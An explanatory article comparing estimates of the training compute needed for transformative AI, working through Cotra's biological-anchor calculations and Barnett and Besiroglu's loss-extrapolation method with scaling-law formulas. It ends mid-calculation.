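# How much training compute would transformative AI need? Comparing the estimates and explaining their spread

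## What a compute requirement says, and what it leaves out

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose economic effect would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Developers have improved AI systems largely by using more computation to train them, so several forecasters have tried to estimate the compute requirement for TAI, which is the least training computation that would produce it with the methods of a stated year.

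The estimates differ by as much as a factor of about ten trillion, and both extremes come from one report. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, compared training an AI with computation in living things, from one person's brain to the whole of animal evolution. Her medians range from about 10^28 to about 10^41 arithmetic operations, according to a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, instead extrapolated measured trends in language models. Using that method, Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* that fewer than about 10^35 operations would probably be enough, and his best guess was closer to 10^32.

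### Operations, parameters and tokens

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second. Nvidia's H100 chip performs at most about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, according to Epoch AI. A hundred thousand H100s running at that peak would perform 10^28 FLOP in under ten months, but they would need about eight trillion years to perform 10^41. Forecasters compare numbers this far apart in orders of magnitude (OOM), each a factor of ten, so 10^28 and 10^41 differ by 13 OOM.

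A neural network is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and computes a probability for every possible next token. During training, a program compares those probabilities with the token that came next in the text, adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable, and repeats this through the rest of the text. Inference is the use of the trained model, with its parameters fixed.

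For N parameters and D training tokens, the total is close to

C ≈ 6ND.

Brown and colleagues explain where the six comes from in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Each token passes forward through the network and meets each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. A backward pass then works out how to adjust the parameters. It computes two sets of derivatives, each costing about as much as the forward pass, and so adds 4. The rule ignores some smaller costs, notably part of the mechanism by which tokens influence one another. GPT-3 has about 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

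C ≈ 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

Cotra's lowest median estimate is about 30,000 times GPT-3's training compute. Inference needs only the forward pass, so GPT-3 uses two FLOP per parameter, or about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP, for each token it processes or generates.

The rule is still standard, with two adjustments for newer systems. The first is for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, so N counts only the active ones. *UberWeb* (2026) applies this to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but only 13 billion active per token. Its 17 trillion training tokens come to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, whereas counting every parameter would give about thirty times as much. The second is for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and is trained to make the successful ones more likely. *Understanding Reasoning from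 Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts that stage separately, including one forward pass to write the answer, another for a reference model to score it, and the usual training compute. The total is roughly 10 FLOP per parameter for each generated token.

The same amount of training compute can produce very different models. Qwen3-8B, an open model in the *UberWeb* list, took about five times as much compute as GPT-3 despite having a twentieth of the parameters, because its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens. A figure such as 10^35 FLOP therefore doesn't specify the model's size or the amount of training data.

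### From compute to loss

Developers use cross-entropy loss to measure how well a language model predicts text. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The model's cross-entropy loss is the average of these values over a large body of text, measured in units called nats, and a lower loss means better prediction.

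Loss falls with scale in a regular way. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million parameters to over 16 billion, and fitted their losses with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss, which remains even for a perfect predictor because text is inherently unpredictable. For example, the start of a sentence may not determine whether the next word is Monday or Tuesday. A/N^α is the added loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the added loss from its limited training data. Together, these two terms make up the reducible loss. Researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to experiments, and later work has revised them.

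Making the model ten times larger divides A/N^α by 10^α but leaves B/D^β unchanged, so increasing only the model size or only the data can't lower the loss past a certain point. For a fixed amount of compute C = 6ND, the split between size and data that gives the lowest loss is called compute-optimal. Earlier work had suggested using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better on a large range of tasks than DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used the same amount of compute to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens.

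If a larger model needs proportionally more data, an error of one order of magnitude in its estimated size becomes an error of about two orders of magnitude in the estimated training compute. Cotra points this out about her own calculation.

The formula also predicts only loss. It doesn't specify the loss at which a model could run a laboratory or a company, so each forecaster has to supply that link. Cotra bases it on the size of the human brain, while Barnett and Besiroglu base it on how hard it is to tell a model's text from a person's. Applying the formula at 10^35 FLOP also requires extrapolating about eleven orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla, which took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

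### A requirement belongs to a year

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation, so a compute requirement holds only for the algorithms of a given year. Cotra's distribution assumes the architectures and algorithms of 2020, and she expected the distributions for later years to shift lower. Barnett's ceiling of 10^35 FLOP assumes 2022 algorithms, and his best guess of 10^32 FLOP assumes 2023 algorithms.

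How much this matters depends on the speed of algorithmic progress, which forecasters have badly underestimated. Scott Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts that progress at 200% a year, compared with the 30% assumed in the forecasts it reviews. Over the six years from 2020 to 2026, gains of 30% a year would cut a compute requirement by a factor of about five. Gains of 200%, a tripling each year, would cut it by a factor of more than 700. At that rate, two forecasters who agree completely about AI could publish figures that far apart if one used 2020 as the baseline year and the other used 2026.

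### Medians, modes and ceilings

Each forecast is a probability distribution, usually drawn over orders of magnitude of compute. The distributions are wide because each calculation multiplies several uncertain factors. If two factors may each be wrong by a factor of 100, their product can be wrong by a factor of 10,000. Cotra told the podcast host Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that her distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude. She also assigned a 10% probability to the true requirement exceeding anything her biological comparisons allow for.

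Past training runs make the lowest compute requirements less plausible. Cotra gave practically no probability to amounts below about 10^23 FLOP, which DeepMind had already used to train AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II. She also lowered the probability of amounts up to 10^27 FLOP, reasoning that if so little were enough, some company would probably have noticed. Barnett and Besiroglu made a similar adjustment after training runs of about 10^25 FLOP had not transformed the economy.

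The median of a distribution is the amount with half the probability below it and half above. Barnett's best guess is centred on 10^32 FLOP, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. If the curve is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, he gives about a two-thirds probability to the range from 10^29 to 10^35 FLOP. For such a curve, the mean would be useless because a few enormous values in the upper tail pull it above 10^42 FLOP.

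The mode is the most probable value, and in a lopsided distribution it can be far from the median. Barnett's forecast of the arrival date, for example, has a mode of 2029 and a median of 2045.

Barnett and Besiroglu set a soft upper bound by estimating the compute needed to train a model whose writing an expert could not reliably tell from a human's. They argue that such a model must be at least as competent as the people it imitates. Imitation may not be necessary for competence, since a program can play superb Go in a style no human would mistake for human, so the true requirement may be much lower. The bound is soft because it rests on assumptions that could fail, including that the scaling law continues to hold.

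One person's upper bound and central estimate can differ widely. In *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, Barnett gave about 10^40 FLOP as a reasonable hard upper bound and 10^30 to 10^35 as his central estimate, both with 2022 algorithms. Comparing his upper bound with another forecaster's median would show a gap of five to ten orders of magnitude even if the two agreed on the central estimate. Cotra's medians also resemble upper bounds in some ways. Epoch AI describes training one giant model as an unusually brute-force route to transformative AI, and Holden Karnofsky, who recommended her method to a wider audience, titled his defence of it *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

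### Different targets

The forecasters also differ in what they ask the AI to do.

- Cotra's target is AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.
- Barnett and Besiroglu's is a model whose text stays indistinguishable from a human's over long stretches, and Barnett took the length of a scientific manuscript as his yardstick.
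- The models of the economy by Tom Davidson and by Epoch AI (the latter called GATE) aim at full task automation, the point at which AI can do all the tasks that people now do.

Barnett and Cotra define transformative AI differently but have nearly the same economic event in mind. When Barnett forecasts dates, he counts it as having arrived once gross world product exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak, or once one of two rarer conditions holds. Cotra's threshold, a doubling every two and a half years, is growth of about 32% a year. However, they estimate the compute for different proxies for this event. Cotra's is a single trained model that would have this effect if many copies went to work in today's economy, and she thinks it could be somewhat less capable overall than a human. Barnett's is scientific writing indistinguishable from a human's, which may be a harder test, or an easier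 one if the economy turns out to need physical work more than papers. For his personal estimate, Barnett also defines the requirement as the largest training run in the year before transformative AI arrives, which may well exceed the minimum that would have sufficed.

Changing the definition of the target can shift a forecast by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They conclude that definitions cause some of the disagreement among forecasters but not all of it. The choice of target may likewise explain part of a gap between two methods of estimating compute requirements, but it cannot explain the spread among Cotra's medians, which differ by 13 orders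 of magnitude even though they share one target and one algorithmic year.

### Outside the count

A compute requirement covers only one of the things needed to build transformative AI. Cotra named data and training environments as things that could hold back a developer with enough computation. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, adds the cost of researchers and experiments and, above all, the difficulty of having a model attempt the important tasks, and learn from the results, a huge number of times. This is easy when the task is predicting the next word, but much harder when it is running a research programme. Other omissions could make the estimated requirement too high. Many specialised systems might together transform the economy before any single model could, and partly hand-written programs might need far less training.

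A training compute requirement also leaves out the compute needed to run the AI. Epoch AI estimated that all the AI hardware in the world in 2023 could perform at most about 10^22 FLOP/s. Even if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, which is estimated to perform 10^15 FLOP/s, that hardware would have supported only about ten million artificial workers, compared with a human labour force of about three billion. A company could therefore meet the training requirement and still lack the machines to change the economy. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

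Comparing the estimates fairly takes three steps. The first is to rebuild each one from its own inputs, because the headline figure doesn't show the model size and data behind it. The second is to restate them all for the same year's algorithms, which removes differences due only to the choice of year. The third is to trace the remaining gaps to the required model size, the amount of data, and the length of the tasks the model must learn. Where forecasters still differ over those inputs, they disagree about the evidence and about how reliable a guide a brain or a fitted curve is to machines that nobody has trained yet.

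## Rebuilding the brain-based estimate

Cotra treated the human brain as proof that a finite amount of computation can produce general intelligence, and tried to estimate how much was needed. The answer depends on whether the brain's training took one lifetime or the whole of evolution, so she made six estimates, called biological anchors, and gave each a probability of being roughly right. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's model and GATE both take their training requirement from her method.

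Her medians and weights, all for 2020 algorithms, are as follows.

| Anchor | Starting point | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network of roughly brain speed that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A network of roughly brain speed with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
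| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, but with hours or days at a time | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | As for short horizon, but with weeks to decades at a time | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | | | 10% |

The lifetime and evolution anchors count the computation in living brains. The other four start from the speed of one human brain and use a scaling law to estimate how much training a neural network of about that speed would need.

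### How fast the brain computes

Joe Carlsmith estimated the brain's speed in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Neurons don't perform floating-point operations, so there are none to count. A shorter version of the report on Open Philanthropy's website compares the problem to working out how many bricks a bridge needs when the only existing bridge may be made of steel. A builder can't count the bricks in a steel bridge, but can estimate how many would do the same job.

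Carlsmith's best guess has a median of about 10^15 FLOP/s. This figure applies to one particular way of modelling the brain, and he warned that it isn't the brain's unique "equivalent" in FLOP/s. In his report, the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections through which neurons signal each other, and each one fires between 0.1 and 2 times a second. That makes between 10^13 and 2 × 10^15 signals a second, so 10^15 FLOP/s allows between half an operation and a hundred operations per signal. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, note that the estimates Carlsmith cites run from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, a range of nearly ten orders of magnitude.

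Cotra took 10^15 FLOP/s as her central estimate for the brain and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, because the network designs of 2020 were probably less efficient than the brain's. Paul Christiano, one of her advisers, had briefly compared several human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the human-made versions tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run. Cotra's framework also implied that the best models of 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, and she saw no obvious conflict with the evidence. The factor of ten is still a judgement, and she put a wide distribution around it.

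The resulting figure is 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that data is three or four words, according to Anson Ho's summary for Epoch AI.

### From speed to size

The scaling law needs a parameter count, which Cotra derived from the speed. Each pass of data through a standard neural network takes a roughly fixed number of operations per parameter, which she put at between 1 and 100.

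She then estimated that the model would have to make 0.1 to 10 passes a second. That range covers the firing rate of synapses as well as human reading and reaction speeds. People read about four words a second, so a language model that handles one token per pass could keep up by making a few passes a second. A model that had to react as fast as a fighter pilot would need about ten.

Multiplying the two ranges gives between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. A model running at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second would therefore have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. The midpoint of that range on a log scale is 10^15. Cotra chose about 3 × 10^14 because she expected researchers to favour designs with fewer parameters, which need less training data. Her figure is slightly below the number of synapses in the brain and about 1,700 times GPT-3's parameter count.

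The ratio is only a rule of thumb based on the networks of 2020. Mixture-of-experts models do fewer operations per parameter. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did far more, combining an enormous amount of calculation with a small number of learned values.

### The training formula

Cotra calculates training compute for the three horizon anchors and the genome anchor as

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

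F is the model's speed in FLOP per subjective second, and P is its number of parameters. The model must learn from K × P^α data points, where the central values are about 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α, so a model ten times larger needs about six times as many data points. For 3 × 10^14 parameters, the formula gives 6.5 × 10^14 data points, or about two per parameter.

H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. Each data point lasts for one horizon, so doubling H doubles the compute. Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty.

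One of her own examples is a useful check on the formula. She estimated the cost of training a model to pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a model somewhere between a bee and a mouse in size, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and a speed of 10^11 FLOP per subjective second:

10^11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

At her price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, that would have cost $200 million, which she thought explained why nobody had done it. Her printed working mistakenly raises 10^11 to the power of 0.8, which would give 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Her stated answer follows only if she applied the exponent to the parameter count, 3 × 10^9.

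Cotra derives P from F, so if the brain's speed is ten times Carlsmith's median, F rises by a factor of 10 and P^0.8 by a factor of about 6. The estimate for each of the three horizon anchors then rises by a factor of about 60.

### Three horizon lengths

Cotra thought any horizon from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible, so she split this span into three ranges, each covering a factor of 1,000. Short horizons run from 1 to 1,000 seconds, medium ones from 1,000 to a million seconds (about 12 days), and long ones from a million to a billion seconds (32 years). She spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude within each range, which puts the midpoints at 32 seconds, about 9 hours and about a year. In her text, the long range starts at 8.8 hours, but it must start at a million seconds for its midpoint to be one year.

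Her argument for long horizons starts with how slowly neural networks learn. AlphaStar practised StarCraft for the equivalent of 400,000 years, while people reach a professional level in a few. She argued that a single model could transform the economy only if it learned new skills about as efficiently as people do. She doubted that researchers could write such a learning method by hand, so it would have to be learned during training, a process known as meta-learning. The human learning method evolved through natural selection over generations that lasted months or years. Finding out which of two models learns better might take about as long.

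Several things could shorten the horizon. Most of the difficulty may lie in learning to predict what comes next, which gives feedback at every step. Human supervisors can reward behaviour they expect to pay off later, much as parents reward children for doing homework. Developers might also break a long decision into short pieces of reasoning and train the model on those.

### Putting in the central values

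With a horizon of 32 seconds, the formula gives

10^16 × 32 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

The same calculation gives about 2 × 10^35 FLOP for 8.8 hours and 2 × 10^38 for a year. Cotra's published medians are 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 10^38, so the formula's results are about 20, 7 and 2 times as high.

Some of this looks like rounding. The midpoint horizons rise by a factor of 1,000 from one range to the next and nothing else in the formula changes, so the medians should also rise by a factor of 1,000. Cotra's rise by a factor of more than 3,000. Epoch AI's summary lists different medians, 10^32, 3 × 10^34 and 10^37, which rise by a factor of only about 300. Medians of 3 × 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 3 × 10^37 would rise by exactly 1,000, and both published sets could be rounded versions of them. If so, the formula's results are too high by the same factor, about 6.5, at every horizon.

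Cotra doesn't explain the remaining factor where she presents the medians. She multiplied whole probability distributions, and the median of the result can differ from the product of the central values if some inputs are lopsided or vary together. For example, a higher exponent might go with a lower K. Her later adjustment for amounts of compute that developers had already tried can't be the reason, because it removes low values and so raises the medians. The formula also assumes that training takes as many operations per token as running the model, when it takes about three times as many. Unless K already includes that difference, correcting for it would widen the gap.

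With the genome anchor's inputs, given below, the formula also overshoots, yielding about 3 × 10^34 FLOP, ten times the published median. The genome model has 400,000 times fewer parameters than the other networks, yet the gap is similar, so the cause is probably something all four calculations share, such as the distribution for K. The discrepancy is small compared with distributions that span many orders of magnitude, but it would matter when comparing this estimate with one from another method that is only one or two orders of magnitude away.

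### The genome anchor

Evolution searched through genomes, which contain instructions for growing brains but far less information than the brains themselves. If researchers could do the same, they would have far fewer parameters to train. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, so Cotra set P at 7.5 × 10^8. She kept F at 10^16 and assumed a horizon of 1 to 32 years, with a midpoint of about five years, because this anchor imitates a process that worked across generations. Her median estimate is 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

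She doubted that anyone could design such a model soon. It would have to perform more than ten million operations per parameter every second, whereas ordinary networks perform 1 to 100 per pass. Researchers would need to understand how genes specify a brain, or invent something equally compact. She also had little evidence that standard training methods could successfully search such a space, or that the same scaling law would apply.

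The video game example was also evidence against the genome anchor. Mice have about as much genetic information as people. If the genome determined the cost of learning to learn, training a small model to master new games would have cost only $2 million to $3 million in 2020. Many laboratories could afford that, but none had succeeded. Cotra found the anchor more persuasive as a guess about how much of an ordinary network's training would have to involve long tasks, and mainly for that reason she gave it a weight of 10%.

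### The lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor needs no parameter count or horizon. Cotra assumed that an intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

That is only ten times the compute used for AlphaStar. She raised it by three orders of magnitude, to 10^27 FLOP, and called the size of the increase somewhat arbitrary.

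Her main reason was that AI systems already needed far more experience than people. GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text, and OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, practised for about 200 lifetimes. The comparison with natural objects also suggests a bigger disadvantage for training a model than for running one. A lifetime of learning resembles making something, and Christiano found that human products typically took 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to manufacture as their natural counterparts. Babies may also start with useful knowledge from evolution, such as a feel for faces or how objects move, that a model would have to acquire during training.

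Cotra then put a distribution around 10^27 FLOP, with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a longer tail on the high side. Much of the probability still fell on amounts of compute that companies could already afford, which is partly why she gave the anchor a weight of only 5%.

### The evolution anchor

For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons by the total rate of computation in all animals at a typical moment. Animals split from other complex life about 600 million years ago, which she rounded to 10^16 seconds.

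The total at any moment depends mostly on very small animals. There are between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes, a group of tiny worms, alive today. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, and Cotra assumed that each worm performs about 10^4 FLOP/s. With 10^21 worms, the total is 10^25 FLOP/s. All living humans together perform slightly less, about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, and for most of evolutionary history there were none. She therefore took a nematode as the average ancestor:

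10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP.

Some of the rounding is rough. Six hundred million years is closer to 2 × 10^16 seconds, which would double the answer, and the range for the number of nematodes alone could move it by a factor of ten either way.

Cotra saw ways to improve on evolution, since its populations were probably far larger than necessary and survival is a noisy test of intelligence. She left the median at 10^41 anyway, partly because she might have undercounted evolution's computation, which could include the precursors of neurons or the chemistry of DNA in animals with hardly any nervous system. She also noticed that cutting the median by several orders of magnitude would put this anchor below the long-horizon one, which would be odd because the evolution anchor assumes a less efficient search. To allow for routes that need less compute, she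 gave the distribution a long tail on the low side.

### Removing amounts already tried

Before combining the anchors, Cotra ruled out amounts below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and discounted those between 10^23 and 10^27. The share of probability she kept in that range rose evenly with each order of magnitude, so 10^25 FLOP kept half of its original probability. She then rescaled each curve to total 100% again.

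This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. The short-horizon anchor lost about 10%, and each of the others lost less than 5%. Rescaling hides these losses on a chart, so Cotra took them into account again when she chose the weights.

The evidence behind this step has grown since 2020. Ahuja and Schmidt cite an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Cotra's adjustment kept almost 60% of the probability at that level. GPT-4 also used better algorithms than those of 2020. Matching it with 2020 algorithms would have taken somewhat more compute, so its failure to transform the economy is evidence that even this larger amount would not be enough at 2020 efficiency. Repeating the adjustment today would remove more of the lifetime anchor's probability and some of the short-horizon anchor's.

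### Weighting the anchors

Cotra set the weights by starting with the highest compute requirements and working down. She placed 10% above the evolution anchor and could see a case for 25%, but not for 50%. Her reason was that AI systems had already learned some skills that evolution selected for, such as recognising objects, with a minute fraction of evolution's computation. AlphaStar's whole training run used about as much computation as all animals together perform in a hundredth of a second, at 10^25 FLOP/s.

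She next put an 80% probability on the long-horizon anchor's compute, or less, being enough. That left 10% for the evolution anchor. She regarded the long-horizon anchor as a naive default, because it uses standard or slightly pessimistic assumptions for every input and allows for no shortcuts. However, she accepted that someone else might reasonably replace the 80% with a figure closer to one third.

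The three anchors that require the least compute received 35% of the weight, with 5% for lifetime, 20% for short horizon and 10% for genome. Several researchers had told her that learning to predict what happens next might account for most of the training compute, which favoured short horizons. The medium-horizon anchor received the most weight, 30%. If the natural horizon is several months, she thought clever training methods could quite plausibly shorten it by two or three orders of magnitude, and less plausibly by five or six. The long-horizon anchor received 15%. Epoch AI's summary instead gives 15% for short horizons and 20% for long horizons, with the same total for the three horizon anchors.

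All these weights are Cotra's personal judgements, and she said that people with different intuitions would choose differently. Each weight is the probability that the minimum compute requirement follows that anchor's distribution. The 5% for the lifetime anchor is therefore not the probability that 10^28 FLOP would be enough, because the lower tails of the other anchors' distributions also contribute to that probability.

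### The combined median

Cotra presents the weighted mixture as a curve without stating its median alongside it, but the weights and medians in the table are enough to approximate it. The three lowest anchors hold 35% of the probability, and the lower half of the medium-horizon anchor adds 15%. If the anchors didn't overlap, the mixture's median would therefore be the medium-horizon median, 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

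The anchors do overlap, which raises the estimate. Suppose each anchor is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of three to five orders of magnitude, and the remaining 10% of the probability lies above them all. The combined median is then between 1 × 10^35 and 2 × 10^35 FLOP. The medians and weights in the Epoch AI summary give a similar result. About 10^35 FLOP is therefore a fair reading of Cotra's 2020 estimate, but her actual curves are lopsided in places, so the approximation alone introduces an uncertainty of perhaps a factor of three.

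### A review of the evolution anchor

Ahuja and Schmidt collected criticisms of the evolution anchor and estimated how far each would move it. Several concern the environment, because anyone who reran evolution on a computer would have to simulate the animals' surroundings as well as their brains. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, suggested using existing simulations as a guide. Running the hardware for the video game Minecraft, or for a model of the atmosphere, for a billion years would add between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is negligible next to 10^41. A blogger called Meandering Moose instead imagined simulating living things and their surroundings atom by atom, and reached 10^60 FLOP. The right figure depends on how detailed the simulated environment must be for intelligence to evolve, and Ahuja and Schmidt found no reliable way to decide that.

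Another objection is that people may be the product of extraordinary luck. Intelligent beings will always find that their own planet produced intelligent life, even if most similar planets never do. Ege Erdil, another forecaster, estimated that correcting for this could raise the requirement by up to six orders of magnitude. He also argued that no correction may be needed, based on how recently the relevant abilities evolved. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI researcher, argued for a lower requirement because evolutionary search is much less efficient than modern training methods, and he would cut the anchor's weight from 10% to 3%.

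Erdil also proposed using energy to set an upper limit on evolution's computation. The Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^24 joules of sunlight a year, and Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. After allowing for the inefficiency of real physical systems, he arrived at a limit of 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt thought this approach was promising but its result was too loose. They replaced Landauer's limit with human efficiency, assuming that people turn energy into computation better than the average process on Earth. Their upper bounds are about 2 × 10^40 FLOP using the whole body's energy consumption and 6 × 10^40 using the brain's alone, both slightly below Cotra's median. Their best guesses are much lower, about 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37.

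Ahuja and Schmidt's written explanation doesn't reproduce their upper bounds. Someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses about 100 watts, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s gives 10^13 FLOP per joule. Multiplying by 4 × 10^24 joules of sunlight a year for a billion years gives 4 × 10^46 FLOP, more than two million times the lower of the two bounds. They mention that about half of the sunlight never reaches the ground, but this would only halve the answer. Their spreadsheet must include a much larger reduction or an error, so 2 × 10^40 is a weak upper bound. They were wary of the exercise and called converting evolution into FLOP weird.

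The dispute has little effect on the combined estimate, because the evolution anchor has only 10% of the weight and is far above the middle of the combined distribution. In the approximate calculation above, lowering the anchor's median from 10^41 to 2 × 10^40 FLOP reduces the combined median by about a tenth. Using the best guesses would roughly halve the combined median.

### Cotra's 2022 revision

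Two years after her report, Cotra moved her forecast earlier. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave transformative AI a 15% probability by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. According to Epoch AI, her original model had given about 8% by 2030 and 47% by 2050.

Cotra revised her dates partly because AI had progressed surprisingly quickly. Her other main reasons directly affect the compute requirement. She lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, which makes a smaller model more likely to qualify. She also became more optimistic about training on short horizons, which favours the 10^31 FLOP anchor over those at 3 × 10^34 and 10^38. The revised dates can't be converted directly into a new compute requirement, because they also depend on spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress.

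Moving ten percentage points of weight from each of the medium- and long-horizon anchors to short horizons would double the short-horizon weight to 40%. In the same approximate calculation, this would lower the combined median by a factor of 20 to 30, to between 4 × 10^33 and 10^34 FLOP.

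## Rebuilding the loss-extrapolation estimate

Barnett and Besiroglu called their method the Direct Approach because it extrapolates the loss of language models directly, without a comparison with brains.

Barnett had tried a simpler version in 2021. He plotted how well successive models predicted text, drew a trend line, and noted when it would reach estimates of human-level prediction. In *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, he explained that this approach fails if "human-level" means the irreducible loss E in the scaling law. No finite model can reach E, because the other two terms shrink as models grow but never vanish. He needed a target slightly above E and a reason for choosing it. He and Besiroglu based the target on how much of a model's text a judge would have to read to tell that a person hadn't written it.

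### Loss as a distance from human text

Let p be the probabilities with which human text continues at each point, and q the probabilities a model gives. The model's cross-entropy loss on human text has two parts:

L = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of human text, the average surprise left for a reader who knew p exactly. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprise from using q instead of p, and it is zero only when the two match.

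For example, suppose human text were a series of fair coin tosses and a model gave heads a probability of 60%. The entropy would be 0.693 nats per toss and the model's loss 0.714, a divergence of about 0.020 nats.

Barnett and Besiroglu treat E in the scaling law as the entropy of human text. The reducible loss, A/N^α + B/D^β, is then the model's divergence from human text, which we can calculate from the model's size, N, and the amount of training data, D.

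### How many tokens a judge needs

An ideal judge who knows both p and q reads a text one token at a time, starting with even odds on whether a person or the model wrote it. After each token, the judge multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probabilities that p and q gave that token, which adds the logarithm of that ratio to the log odds. If a person wrote the text, each token adds KL(p‖q) on average in favour of the right answer.

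The judge stops on reaching a chosen confidence g in either direction. Statisticians call this procedure a sequential probability ratio test. At 90% confidence, the judge stops when the odds reach 9 to 1 either way, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. The judge will be right nine times in ten, so the average evidence for the truth at that point is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.76 nats. Dividing by the evidence per token gives

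expected tokens ≈ (2g − 1) × ln(g/(1 − g)) / KL.

Barnett and Besiroglu derive a longer formula, which reduces to this one when the judge starts at even odds and uses the same threshold for both verdicts. In the coin example, the judge would need about 86 tosses.

Halving the divergence doubles the number of tokens a judge needs to tell the model's text from a person's. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) therefore describes lowering a model's loss as making it survive longer in a Turing test.

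Unlike coin tosses, words depend on the words before them. To apply the formula to language, Barnett and Besiroglu assume that text is stationary, meaning its statistics are the same throughout, and ergodic, meaning a long enough sample represents the whole. Under these assumptions, the average evidence per token still approaches the divergence as the passage gets longer.

Real judges don't know p or q. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a person responds to each token in the same direction as the ideal judge, but more weakly by a constant factor, called the slowdown factor. They show that a judge who overlooks most of the evidence would need the same number of tokens on average as this person. With a slowdown factor of 53, that judge would notice about 2% of the evidence.

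A model's k-performance is the number of tokens a particular judge needs to recognise its output. Their example is a chess program that a grandmaster can recognise only after 250 moves on average. Most games end well before that, so the grandmaster usually couldn't identify the program within one game. From this they conclude that the program must play about as well as a grandmaster.

### The central case

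The central inputs are a slowdown factor of 53 and a text of 21,000 tokens, or about 16,000 words. At 90% confidence, the divergence must be no more than

53 × 1.758 / 21,000 ≈ 0.0044 nats per token.

The constants from Hoffmann and colleagues are A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Compute is lowest when α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β, which means that limited model size accounts for 0.002003 nats of the divergence and limited data for 0.002433. Solving for each gives

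N = (406.4 / 0.002003)^(1/0.34) ≈ 4.07 × 10^15 parameters,

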